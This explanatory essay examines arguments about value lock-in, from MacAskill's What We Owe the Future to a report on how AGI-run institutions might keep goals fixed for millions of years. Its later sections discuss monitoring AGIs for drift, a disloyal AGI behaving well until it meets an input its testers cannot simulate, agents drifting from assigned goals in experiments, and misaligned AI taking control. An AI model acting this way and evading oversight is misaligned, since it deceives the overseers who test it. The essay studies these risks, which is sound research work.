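Another project moves 1 percentage point from extinction to survival. If survivors are sure to reach the good future, its benefit is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If they have only a probability *p* of reaching it and otherwise end up in the mediocre state, the benefit is

0.01 × (40 + 60*p*)

The two projects are equally valuable when *p* is one third. If survivors are less likely than that to reach the good future, improving the future is worth more than making survival more likely.

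Now suppose the mediocre state does not last. Say the future is a million years long, and the state has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of giving way to the good one. It will last about 10,000 years on average, or 1 per cent of the future. The benefit of avoiding it falls from 0.6 to 0.006, while preventing extinction is worth almost 1 whatever *p* is, because even survivors who start badly soon recover. Preventing extinction is now more than 160 times as valuable as avoiding the mediocre state.

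A bad state therefore has to last for a large part of this future to matter as much as extinction. A regime that lasted for the thousand years in Caplan's estimate would be horrific for the people living under it, but it would take up only a thousandth of that time.

The example also assumes that each project can shift the odds by the same amount. If the effort that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point could instead lower the chance of a permanent mediocre state by 2 points, the second benefit would be 1.2 and would always be larger. Beckstead thought smaller trajectory changes might be easier to make, but he had no measurements to support this.

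Forethought's *Better futures* makes a similar comparison with more extreme numbers. Suppose humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation achieves only 1 per cent of the value it could. The shortfall among survivors is then almost 10,000 times as large as the loss from the remaining risk of extinction (0.99 × 0.99 against 0.01 × 0.01). This compares the size of the two problems, but not whether people can reduce them. If the shortfall would persist whatever people did today, its size would give them no reason to work on it.

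### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a more concrete reason to expect lasting states in his 2021 blog series *Most important century*. He imagined digital people, human minds that run on computers in virtual environments. If they could be copied like software, a small group could quickly become an enormous workforce and soon develop technologies that seemed centuries away. The result might be a stable civilisation spanning the galaxy.

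Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists causes of change in today's societies: people age and die, populations grow or shrink, and natural events disrupt plans. Advanced technology could greatly weaken all of these causes. Digital people need not age, and whoever runs a virtual environment could decide how many people live there and what the weather is like. They might also program the environment to restore itself whenever some chosen feature, such as who holds power, began to change.

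Karnofsky acknowledged that competition between societies might continue and prevent lock-in. He distinguished futures where someone deliberately locks in a civilisation, futures where competition leads to a predictable result, and futures that stay truly open.

Rivalry within a society could also continue. Sandberg's figures suggest that rivals remove far more dictators than old age does, so abolishing death would not be enough. Control over the environment might be enough, since it is hard to plot against someone who can alter your surroundings. Karnofsky gives a reason to think the inhabitants would be easier to control, but he does not show who would control the people running the computers, and they could still fall out with one another.

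Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points of the series and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Hanson had already criticised it on his blog. No detailed technical report supported it, and Karnofsky linked instead to informal notes by Riedel, a physicist who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

Riedel's main claim in the notes was that if an AGI singleton formed and its values did not change, digital error correction could preserve those values for an extraordinarily long time. This gave Karnofsky a mechanism for lock-in, which Beckstead had lacked. It left open whether a singleton would form, whether an AGI's values would stay fixed as it learned, and what would happen in a world with several powers. Forethought later published a fuller treatment that Riedel wrote with Finnveden and Shulman.

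### A reason to choose one kind of work over another

Early AI writers treated permanence as a reason to build superintelligence carefully, and longtermists went on to use it as a reason to spend money and careers on some problems rather than others. Tracking asteroids can affect only whether humanity survives, whereas work on AI or institutional design might also affect what survivors do with the future. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) lists trajectory changes alongside extinction and other catastrophes as effects to compare.

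The argument also stopped depending on a superintelligence that seizes power. In Karnofsky's version, digital people could still be in charge. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a less dramatic possibility in which people can edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become unshakeably certain of his faith without a machine forcing him to.

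Dropping the takeover lets people who find a sudden takeoff implausible accept the argument. But a machine with a decisive advantage and a fixed goal would have both the power to settle the future and a reason to do so. Without such a machine, longtermists had to explain why people would gain that much power and want to use it this way. They also needed evidence of contingency, which MacAskill looked for in history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

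## What did What We Owe the Future argue about value lock-in?

MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* for general readers. In it, he looks to history for evidence that the values guiding civilisation could have turned out differently. He defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or a set of them, "persist for an extremely long time". The values need not be bad or last for ever. A world permanently divided between two rival creeds would also count, because the definition allows a set of value systems.

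In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares a society's values to glass. People can blow molten glass into many shapes, but it keeps its shape once it cools. He thinks today's glass is still soft but is cooling. The contents of the New Testament hardened in this way. A fourth-century Greek Bible, the Codex Sinaiticus, includes two books, *Barnabas* and *The Shepherd*, that are missing from the New Testament today. The US Constitution has hardened too. James Madison proposed its latest amendment in 1789, but it wasn't ratified until 1992, after a Texas undergraduate came across it in 1982 and campaigned for it, which MacAskill calls "something of a fluke" in the book's *End Notes*.

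### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill assesses the long-run value of a change by three quantities. Significance (S) is the average value that the new state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence (P) is how long that state lasts. Contingency (C) is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed without the action that caused it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a technical treatment. Multiplying the three gives the value that the action contributed:

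value = S × P × C

Glyptodonts, a group of large armoured mammals, died out about 12,000 years ago, probably because people hunted them. Their extinction is extremely persistent because it may last until the end of the universe. But MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because if those hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, others would probably have killed them later. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written it.

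Suppose a ban on slavery improves the world by 10 units a year and lasts for 1,000 years. If the ban would otherwise have come a century later, its contingency, C, is 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the campaign for it was worth 10 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 units. If the ban instead lasts a million years, C falls to 0.0001 and the campaign is still worth 1,000 units, because it still only brought the ban forward by a century. Causing a change has little effect on the far future if the change would soon have happened anyway, however long it lasts.

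MacAskill warns in a note that one cannot just multiply the average values of S, P and C. He doesn't expect this to matter much for his purposes, but it could matter a great deal for lock-in. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, a value system lasts a million years but would have won whatever anyone did, so C is 0. In the other, it lasts 100 years and depends entirely on one campaign, so C is 1. Multiplying the averages credits the campaign with about 250,000 years of the value system's existence, but the true expected figure is 50. This error is a concern for anyone who thinks the most durable values are the ones every civilisation eventually reaches.

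### Confucians and Cathars

Ancient China went through a period of competing philosophies known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucians taught self-cultivation, respect for parents and obedience to authority. Legalists thought people were naturally wicked and recommended heavy punishments and a powerful army. Daoists distrusted rigid social rules. Mohists condemned luxury and nepotism, and some of them formed armed groups to defend weaker cities.

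The state of Qin, which followed Legalist advice, conquered its rivals in 221 BC and tried to suppress the other schools, but its dynasty fell after 15 years. Happier World's *What is value lock-in*, a video script based on the book, retells this story. The Han dynasty later gave official support to Confucianism, which remained central to Chinese government, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century.

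MacAskill uses this history to show an open period giving way to a long, rigid one. It is also reasonable evidence that the outcome was contingent, since Legalism might have survived if the Qin dynasty had been luckier or better run. But the Legalists lost power within a generation, even though they had conquered all their rivals and had a state to enforce their views.

MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade as evidence that powerful people try to entrench their values. In 1209, crusaders sent by Pope Innocent III attacked the Cathars of southern France, whom the Church regarded as heretics, and massacred the inhabitants of Béziers. The war lasted until 1229, and inquisitors then pursued the remaining Cathars until the movement disappeared in the fourteenth century.

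*Favorite Quotes from “What We Owe The Future” by William MacAskill* (Hemerlein, 2023) reproduces MacAskill's explanation of why cultures commonly entrench themselves. Chance helps determine which value system first becomes most powerful in a place, but that system can then remain dominant by suppressing its competitors. Cultures that do not entrench themselves are more likely to die out, so those that survive tend to be good at it.

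These cases support the premises of motive and contingency, but they cannot show that any value system could last for a million years. Confucianism's official standing lasted about 2,000 years at most. Permanently destroying a rival creed also does not guarantee that the victor's creed will last. The Church eliminated the Cathars, but by the 1560s Protestants controlled many towns in the Cathars' former region.

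A reviewer in the magazine The Philosopher objected that such episodes make the future seem as easy to understand as the past. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to steer history, since nobody in 300 BC could have known which school would win. MacAskill can accept this and still argue that more than one school could have won.

### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

Slavery existed in the early farming civilisations of Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China. In many agricultural societies, enslaved people made up perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the population. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. Other countries abolished slavery over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. MacAskill asks whether abolition would have happened anyway.

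In 1944, the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery largely because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable. Research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy remained profitable well into the nineteenth century. A second explanation, which MacAskill associates with the historian David Eltis, is that liberal ideas made abolition very likely. Once people believed that everyone had equal rights, they faced pressure to oppose slavery in order to be consistent.

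MacAskill answers that people tolerate moral inconsistency for long periods. They are outraged by cruelty to dogs and cats, yet billions of animals suffer in factory farms every year. Most countries accept alcohol and tobacco while banning other drugs. These examples show that liberal societies could have tolerated slavery for longer than they did, but not that it would have lasted indefinitely.

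MacAskill relies most on the historian Christopher Brown, who wrote that "antislavery organizing was odd rather than inevitable". Wyman-McCarthy, also a historian of slavery, writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy notes, however, that Brown and MacAskill emphasise different kinds of contingency. Brown stresses the historical moment, because the American Revolution had made Britons argue about freedom and the proper purpose of their empire, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. If the moment was decisive, equally determined activists might have failed fifty years earlier, and reformers today cannot count on a similar opportunity.

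Abolition could also be contingent over a few generations but not in the long run. In her Asterisk review of *What We Owe the Future*, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggests that slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer without the abolitionists, and she finds it hard to count their success as a longtermist achievement. By the arithmetic above, even two extra centuries of slavery would be a tiny part of a million-year future. MacAskill's best reply is that an earlier end to slavery matters much more if lock-in is near. If AGI had arrived while slavery was still legal, slavery might have become permanent.

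Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill's account of abolition gives too much credit to moral entrepreneurs such as the Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay. The book never mentions Toussaint Louverture, a leader of the Haitian revolution, or Abraham Lincoln, and it pays little attention to war or to the compensation paid to slave owners. MacAskill does credit enslaved rebels with helping to end slavery. Even if wars and revolts did more than persuasion to end it, abolition was probably no less contingent, since the outcome of a war often depends on accidents. But the objection weakens the lesson that persuasion is the way to improve values, because many slaveholders gave up slavery without being persuaded.

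It is also unclear whether the decisive causes of abolition were recent. Bayesian Investor's review, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), calls the evidence about what would have happened without the Quakers fairly weak. It attributes most of the pressure for abolition to a much older cultural change that attracted Protestants to universal rules, a view it credits to Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution. MacAskill accepts that something like this might be true. Even if abolition depended on that earlier change, the people responsible for the change could hardly have foreseen its effect on slavery. This is a problem for longtermists, who need to influence the distant future in a direction they can predict.

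### What AGI adds

MacAskill argues that AGI could remove two causes of past changes in values: the deaths of the people who held those values and the rise of rival groups. An AGI that can be copied to new hardware would never have to die.

MacAskill describes three ways people could extend their values into the future. They could build AGI agents whose goals closely match their own, give an AGI the goal of achieving a future they specify, or upload their own minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine whether such goals would stay fixed.

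AGI could also give one group the power to impose its values. A country could enlarge its workforce by building more AI workers. MacAskill cites a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that if these workers keep becoming more productive, growth accelerates until it reaches physical limits. That could turn a slight head start into the decisive lead that Bostrom described. MacAskill thinks private companies might also gain power on a scale not seen since the East India Company, which in effect ruled large areas of India.

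Early AI writers mainly feared that a superintelligence would have the wrong goal, and alignment was meant to prevent this. MacAskill takes that danger seriously, but he is much more concerned about people locking in bad human values. Alignment makes this easier, because a dictator needs an AGI that does what he wants. Yudkowsky had already worried that programmers might make the moral opinions of their own generation permanent, and MacAskill makes this kind of mistake central to the lock-in argument.

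People who cause lock-in could have good intentions. Chappell's (2022) *Review of What We Owe the Future* describes lock-in as settling prematurely on values that might be harmful or incomplete. A humane reformer of 1850 who wanted to end slavery might still have thought it right for husbands to control their wives' property. If he had built a perfectly obedient AGI to enforce his ideals forever, it would have protected people from slavery but kept wives legally subordinate.

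### How one worldview could dominate

MacAskill also describes how one value system might spread across the world. Conquest is the most dramatic way, and he thinks it may well be the most likely. A culture could also gain power by attracting immigrants, having more children, or thriving better in a new environment. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* notes his concern that the first settlers in space might set laws and norms that determine who can use other planets long afterwards.

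Once a single value system dominated, it would face much less pressure to change. MacAskill compares this to the history of the human species. Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other species died out soon after *Homo sapiens* entered their territory, and they have essentially no chance of coming back and taking over the world.

However, ideas are easier to revive than species. Mohism faded as an organised movement after the Qin conquest, but its texts survived, and Chinese scholars took a new interest in them many centuries later. A dominant ideology can also split. The Soviet Union and communist China shared an official doctrine but were open enemies by the 1960s. Removing outside rivals does not guarantee agreement among the winners, which is why MacAskill's case for permanence depends so heavily on AGI. He later added other mechanisms, including immortal people and lasting self-modification,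 which Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains.

### MacAskill's probabilities

MacAskill puts his estimates in an endnote. He warns that they are extremely uncertain and that he will probably disagree with several of them by the time the book comes out.

| Event | Probability | Condition or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Value lock-in at some point in time | Over 80% | Civilisation does not end first; several value systems may be locked in together |
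| Value lock-in this century | Over 10% | None stated |
| Misaligned AI takes control of civilisation this century | About 3% | He finds "misaligned" a vague term |
| Civilisation ends this century | 0.1% to 1% | Excludes takeover by misaligned AI |

The 80 per cent figure covers good values as well as bad ones, and worlds with several lasting value systems as well as worlds with one, so it is not a probability of disaster. This breadth helps explain why MacAskill's estimate for this century is more than thirty times the 0.3 per cent that 80,000 Hours gave for stable totalitarianism. Both of his lock-in figures are minimums, and he does not derive either from data or a model.

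He also thinks the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve. On that estimate, improving the future has over a hundred times the potential upside of ensuring survival. He attributes his main disagreement with Ord to this judgement. Ord thinks a civilisation that avoids major catastrophe for a few centuries has about an even chance of getting close to the best future. MacAskill admits that it is often less clear how to improve the future than how to prevent extinction.

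### Keeping the future open

MacAskill wants to delay lock-in and to improve the values that would guide the future if it happened. Removing the risk would be better still. If people could trust that nobody would lock in their own values, they would have less reason to race to lock in theirs first. Ideally, humanity would then spend many centuries on a long reflection before doing anything irreversible.

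For the nearer future, MacAskill recommends avoiding smaller lock-ins and encouraging political experiments and cultural diversity. He doesn't think a society is morally better because it grows faster or has more children, so he wants views to spread through reason, reflection and empathy, which requires free speech of some kind. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. A review in the British magazine Prospect supports this focus on broad principles, arguing that betting everything on one political or religious morality would leave no way to correct it.

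One experiment MacAskill suggests is charter cities, new cities that can set many of their own laws. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls several of his suggestions, including this one, quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive, and says that longtermists need more help from historians and political scientists. Even if the objection is right about charter cities, it doesn't undermine the case for variety, since states and provinces within existing countries already try out different policies.

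Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) questions whether the present is an open period. MacAskill offers no measure of how easily a society's values can change, and he himself writes of a "single global culture". But a fairly uniform culture can still change quickly. Massachusetts became the first US state to legalise gay marriage in 2004, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide eleven years later. Without a general measure, though, nobody can say how quickly values are becoming fixed, and one example doesn't provide one.

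The long reflection faces a more serious problem, which the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised in an interview with MacAskill. If today's better values are a lucky accident, a thousand years of further change might make them worse. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe. He called this influence "a weak force, unfortunately", and sees the long reflection as a way to let good arguments guide the outcome.

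This answer is consistent with his account of abolition, since a weak force can leave much to chance in any one century. It also means that stopping wars and takeovers would not be enough. The institutions of the long reflection would have to give good arguments more influence than they have usually had, or fashion and propaganda might decide the result.

### Can a society lock in openness?

MacAskill argues that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. If people do nothing, he argues, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power and try to eliminate their competitors may suppress all the others. He compares this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a liberal society restricts intolerant movements that would destroy its freedom.

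A society can, without contradiction, make one rule permanent so that others can change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy but lets parliament change most of its other provisions. Under MacAskill's definition, however, guaranteeing the permanent survival of today's value systems would itself lock in a set of value systems. He needs to protect people's ability to change their values, including by abandoning old ones.

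The rules might not have to be permanent either. Suppose that each year an intolerant movement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seizing power and ending debate for good. The chance of this happening within 1,000 years is about 63 per cent. If protective institutions cut the annual risk to 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 1 per cent, which might be acceptable for a long reflection. Over a million years, however, even the lower risk makes such a takeover almost certain, so a society that wanted to stay open that long would need protections nearly as durable as the lock-in it feared.

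Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, points out that openness is itself a contested value, and that future people might regret inheriting it. He still considers it the prudent choice, because people can close an open society but may be unable to open a closed one. This defence works only if the rules protecting openness can be repealed, but repealable rules give less protection against an intolerant majority.

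Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) argues that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience and to entrenched moral disagreement. Someone who believes that God has revealed the truth may think endless moral exploration tempts people into error. MacAskill could reply that such a person could still keep and preach the faith, and would lose only the power to impose it on everyone else's descendants, though some believers would consider even that a grave loss.

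Caplan's worry about world government also applies to enforcing the rules. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warned that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations could themselves cause lock-in. Dividing enforcement among several bodies would reduce this danger, but would also make it harder to stop a powerful country that ignored the rules.

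Even well-enforced rules for open debate have to specify who may take part, which is already a moral question. A charter written in 1800 to keep debate open forever might have given a voice only to men who owned property. Everyone else would have had to persuade those men to change a rule that the charter made permanent.

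## Could AGI keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years?

MacAskill's case for permanence depended on AGI, but his book left most of the technical detail to others. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, supplies the technical report that Karnofsky had lacked. It first appeared in October 2022, a year before the edition on Forethought's website, and grew partly out of an unfinished report that Riedel had begun at Open Philanthropy. It makes three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

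1. People could preserve very detailed and subtle goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully. The institutions would stop only if something external stopped them or the goals themselves required it.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

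These claims are about whether a permanent institution would be feasible, not how likely it is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean more than that one is conceivable, since they discuss technology that they would expect well-funded people to be able to develop if those people wanted stability. They do not claim that such an institution would be feasible as soon as human-level AGI existed, because developers might need more time to make it stable. They add that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

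### Storing a mind instead of a text

A written text omits most of what an institution's founders thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible. The people who wrote it have more influence today than people who lived before writing, but they did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create.

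An AGI could record much more. While the founders were alive, it could spend a long time asking them how a rule should apply in awkward cases. If the rule required a society to make decisions democratically, they could tell it whether a referendum counts when half the voters have read forged news, and what they want democracy to achieve. It could also store a huge amount of data about the founders and use it to predict their views on cases nobody had raised.

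A computer stores a mind as a long string of ones and zeros, whether the mind's values are subtle or crude. This matters for the contingency premise because if only very simple goals could survive, early events could lead to only a few possible outcomes.

### How copies correct one another

A cosmic ray or a worn part occasionally flips a bit in computer memory, changing a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit, compare them at regular intervals, and reset them all to the majority value.

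Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between one check and the next, and the copies fail independently. With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three flip in the same interval. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about

10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. With eleven copies, at least six have to flip, which happens about 4 times in 10 billion checks. A million years of daily checks comes to about 365 million, so the number of copies makes a large difference:

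| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong at one check | Expected errors in a million years of daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 3.65 million |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 109,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 3,600 |
| 11 | about 4 in 10 billion | 0.16 |
| 13 | about 1.6 in 100 billion | 0.006 |

Going from eleven copies to thirteen takes less than a fifth more storage and makes errors about 27 times rarer.

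Real memory is far more reliable than this. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte, or 8,000 trillion bits, intact for a billion years. Finnveden used a failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a figure for ordinary working memory. At that rate, an unprotected bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving unchanged that long. With three copies of every bit and daily checks, the petabyte would still pick up a million or more errors, but with five copies it would have about a 99.99 per cent chance of staying error-free.

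Finnveden then allowed for larger accidents, such as an earthquake or an accidental deletion. He supposed that the institution kept the data at five sites, that each site had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it on any day, and that replacing it took a day. The chance of always having at least one good site for a billion years is then about 99.96 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The calculation assumes that somebody keeps replacing the hardware, because a magnetic disk left alone for that long might lose its magnetism.

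Trammell pointed out that an institution that spent 96 per cent of its storage on backups might lose to less careful competitors. Even without competitors, it might accept some risk of drift in return for far more usable storage. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this much protection. There are also more efficient codes than plain repetition. The noisy-channel coding theorem implies that, for long enough messages, a small fixed multiple of the original storage is enough to make the chance of error arbitrarily low.

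The institution also has to run its stored minds, and a calculation can go wrong at any step. The institution can correct errors by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. If the unprotected calculation takes w operations, the total work then grows in proportion to w log w. A calculation with a trillion operations needs only about twice as much extra hardware per operation as one with a million.

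All of this assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that once in 10,000 checks, a flood corrupts every copy in the building. The majority would then be wrong about once in 10,000 checks, whether there were eleven copies or a thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest spreading copies across the Earth, and eventually through space, and replacing any that are lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then destroy them all.

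### An easier alignment problem

Storing an institution's goals perfectly does not help if the AGIs that run it pursue other goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count an AGI as aligned if it is good at achieving the institution's goal and never deliberately acts to defeat it, though it may fail by accident. An institution with backups of everything could survive many accidents, but a planned betrayal by its AGIs would be much more dangerous.

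One way to get such an AGI would be to emulate a loyal person's brain. This would copy human goals in great detail, but each copy would also care about its own happiness, so the copies might come into conflict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AGI to arrive before brain emulation and to give its designers more control.

"AGI and Lock-in" accepts that alignment may be very difficult in general but argues that lock-in requires only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a mind far more intelligent than its supervisors. A dominant institution could also spend ten years studying how one model works, whereas a company racing against competitors might lose if it did.

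The AGI's values would not have to match the founders' values exactly. An AGI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every serious violation. Founders might even prefer an imperfect AGI to human heirs, because small losses add up over many successions. Suppose each generation of heirs keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's values. After five generations, only about 77 per cent of the founders' values remain, so an AGI that captured 80 per cent and never handed over power would be more faithful. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can measure values this way.

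The easier version of alignment is enough for lock-in, but a near match may not be enough to make the future good. If Yudkowsky was right that some human values work like factors in a multiplication, an AGI that had all but one of them might permanently maintain an almost worthless world.

In the forum discussion, Michael Plant saw a tension between this argument and the usual fears about AI, because lock-in seems to require that alignment succeeds, while people who expect an AI takeover think it will fail. Finnveden replied that most people who expect a takeover agree alignment is possible given enough time. He quoted Yudkowsky, who fears having only one attempt but thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If alignment fails, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI to end up in charge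 rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

### Why correct learning can change a goal

Error correction ensures that a computer stores the right data and runs its programs properly, but the programs may still reach new conclusions. For example, an AGI whose job is to enforce reverence for one religion would have to keep learning about the people it governs, and it might one day read a strong argument that the religion's central text is a forgery. The argument could weaken its commitment to its task even if the computer made no errors. The backups would then preserve its new attitude as reliably as the old one. A majority vote among the copies would not help if they all read the same argument and reacted the same way.

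Hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments all change people's values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people's values shift in these ways because this was useful to our ancestors, and that designers who understood how training shapes an AGI's goals could reduce or remove the tendency in an AGI. But designers could not remove learning altogether, because an AGI that learned nothing could not cope with a changing world.

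If designers could put the goal in a separate file that learning never altered, they would only have to protect the file. In the forum discussion, Finnveden agreed that this would make the paper's material on drift mostly irrelevant. He had mainly imagined an AGI whose values are spread throughout its thinking, as human values seem to be.

An institution made of such AGIs could limit drift by giving more control to those that had changed least. It could often reset systems with routine jobs to an earlier, tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could watch for catastrophic actions and block them.

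For a difficult new case, the institution could start several unchanged originals and give each one a different summary of the evidence. If their verdicts depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, the verdicts would be determined by something other than the founders' values. The institution could also give an original a short, accurate account of a more experienced system's reasoning. If the original was confident that the reasoning broke a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced system had probably drifted.

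These checks are limited because supervisors can test an AGI only in situations they can simulate. A disloyal AGI could behave well until it saw something they couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to verify. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AGI whenever it meets such an input, or examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think an institution willing to devote a lot of resources could probably build AGIs transparent enough for this, but they are far from certain. They also warn that resetting and testing AGIs in these ways could do great harm if the AGIs were sentient.

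Experiments on present systems suggest a further problem with relying on fresh copies: even an unchanged copy might go wrong if it is briefed by a system that has drifted from its goal. Arike and colleagues found in *Technical Report* (2025) that all the AI agents they evaluated tended to drift further from their assigned goal in long tasks and under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told newer models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, and the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But many did drift when they took over from a weaker model and could see the record of its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The models date from 2025 and got their goals from written instructions, so the results are weak evidence about goals instilled by training.

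### Stopping inquiry

If an argument kept causing trouble, a very cautious institution could refuse to consider it. It could settle the dispute with an option that was poor but not disastrous, and use simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from its other AI systems. It could also halt progress in philosophy, or stop all technological and social change. Values that would not survive scrutiny could then last because nobody was allowed to examine them.

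The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that any filter could do this reliably. He imagined a civilisation that exists to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new material would produce pleasure twice as efficiently as the old one. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, and the new material actually produces something else. A ban on philosophy might not catch this argument, because it looks like engineering. Finnveden answered that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering, and forbidding anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

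Wei Dai also thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than whether it was technically feasible. Suppose the only reliable method wasted 99 per cent of the universe's potential value. A ruler who only wanted one planet to worship him forever might lose little by forbidding philosophy, while someone who wanted to make the best possible use of a galaxy might lose almost everything. Stopping inquiry would therefore be a reasonable sacrifice for some goals but would defeat others, even though a computer could store them all equally well.

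Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rule out that moral reflection leads every civilisation to the same goal. If it does, only institutions that refused to conduct some inquiries could permanently keep a wide range of values.

### When the founders' concepts no longer fit

Most goals refer to other concepts, and learning can change what those concepts mean. Suppose a charter gives every citizen one vote, and after mind copying is invented, a woman makes a million digital copies of herself. The charter does not settle whether she and her copies share one vote or get one each, and the founders may never have had an opinion. A similar problem, known as an ontological crisis, arises when an AI replaces its picture of the world and its goal refers to things that have no clear place in the new one.

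Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider changing concepts an especially difficult case of drift. They suggest that one central source interpret the institution's goals and that the other AGIs follow its rulings. An AGI whose only goal is to do what the central source intends can ask it when unsure. If every AGI interpreted the institution's goals for itself, different regions might reach different answers and come into conflict.

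A central ruling prevents that conflict, but it may not preserve the founders' values. An original that had been in storage for a million years would have to learn a great deal before it could understand the case. What it learned might affect its verdict, just as the hunter-gatherer in the earlier objection to Yudkowsky's proposal might arrive at different values after different educations. If equally fair lessons kept producing different verdicts, the founders' goal would not determine the ruling, and whoever chose the lessons would in effect choose the outcome. That part of the future would not have been locked in under the predictive definition, because even an informed observer could not have foreseen the ruling.

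Such gaps might not matter much if they were rare or minor. A society that banned mind copying would never have to decide how copies vote, but one that kept making discoveries for a million years would probably face many such questions, including some about who counts as a person. The argument that AGI could keep goals fixed is therefore much stronger for a society that stops changing than for one that continues to learn.

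### What could bring down a dominant institution?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a dominant institution has uncontested military and economic power and can produce any number of AGIs that stay aligned.

Ord estimates the chance that natural disasters will cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of escaping both outcomes for a million years. To be likely to last that long, an institution has to be more robust than present-day civilisation.

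Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by AGIs could survive natural disasters and diseases that threaten people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger people worldwide mainly because dust can block sunlight for years and kill the plants people depend on. AGIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy, and they would not catch biological diseases. Somebody would probably have to design a computer virus to infect them, since one is unlikely to evolve by chance when error correction removes nearly all the copying mistakes that evolution needs.

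A rebellion can succeed if a regime's own forces join it or stand aside, or if rebels defeat the forces that remain loyal. If an institution ran its army, police and essential industries with aligned AGIs, its forces would not join a rebellion or stand aside. Strikes would lose their effect because it would not need human workers. To prevent rebels from defeating its loyal forces, it could assign an AGI to watch each person constantly.

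In 2022, nobody could have afforded to have AI systems watch everyone around the clock. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman noted that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together could probably match the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. The world also had only enough chips for a few million such systems. The argument instead depends on computing getting much cheaper and on AGI making the world much richer.

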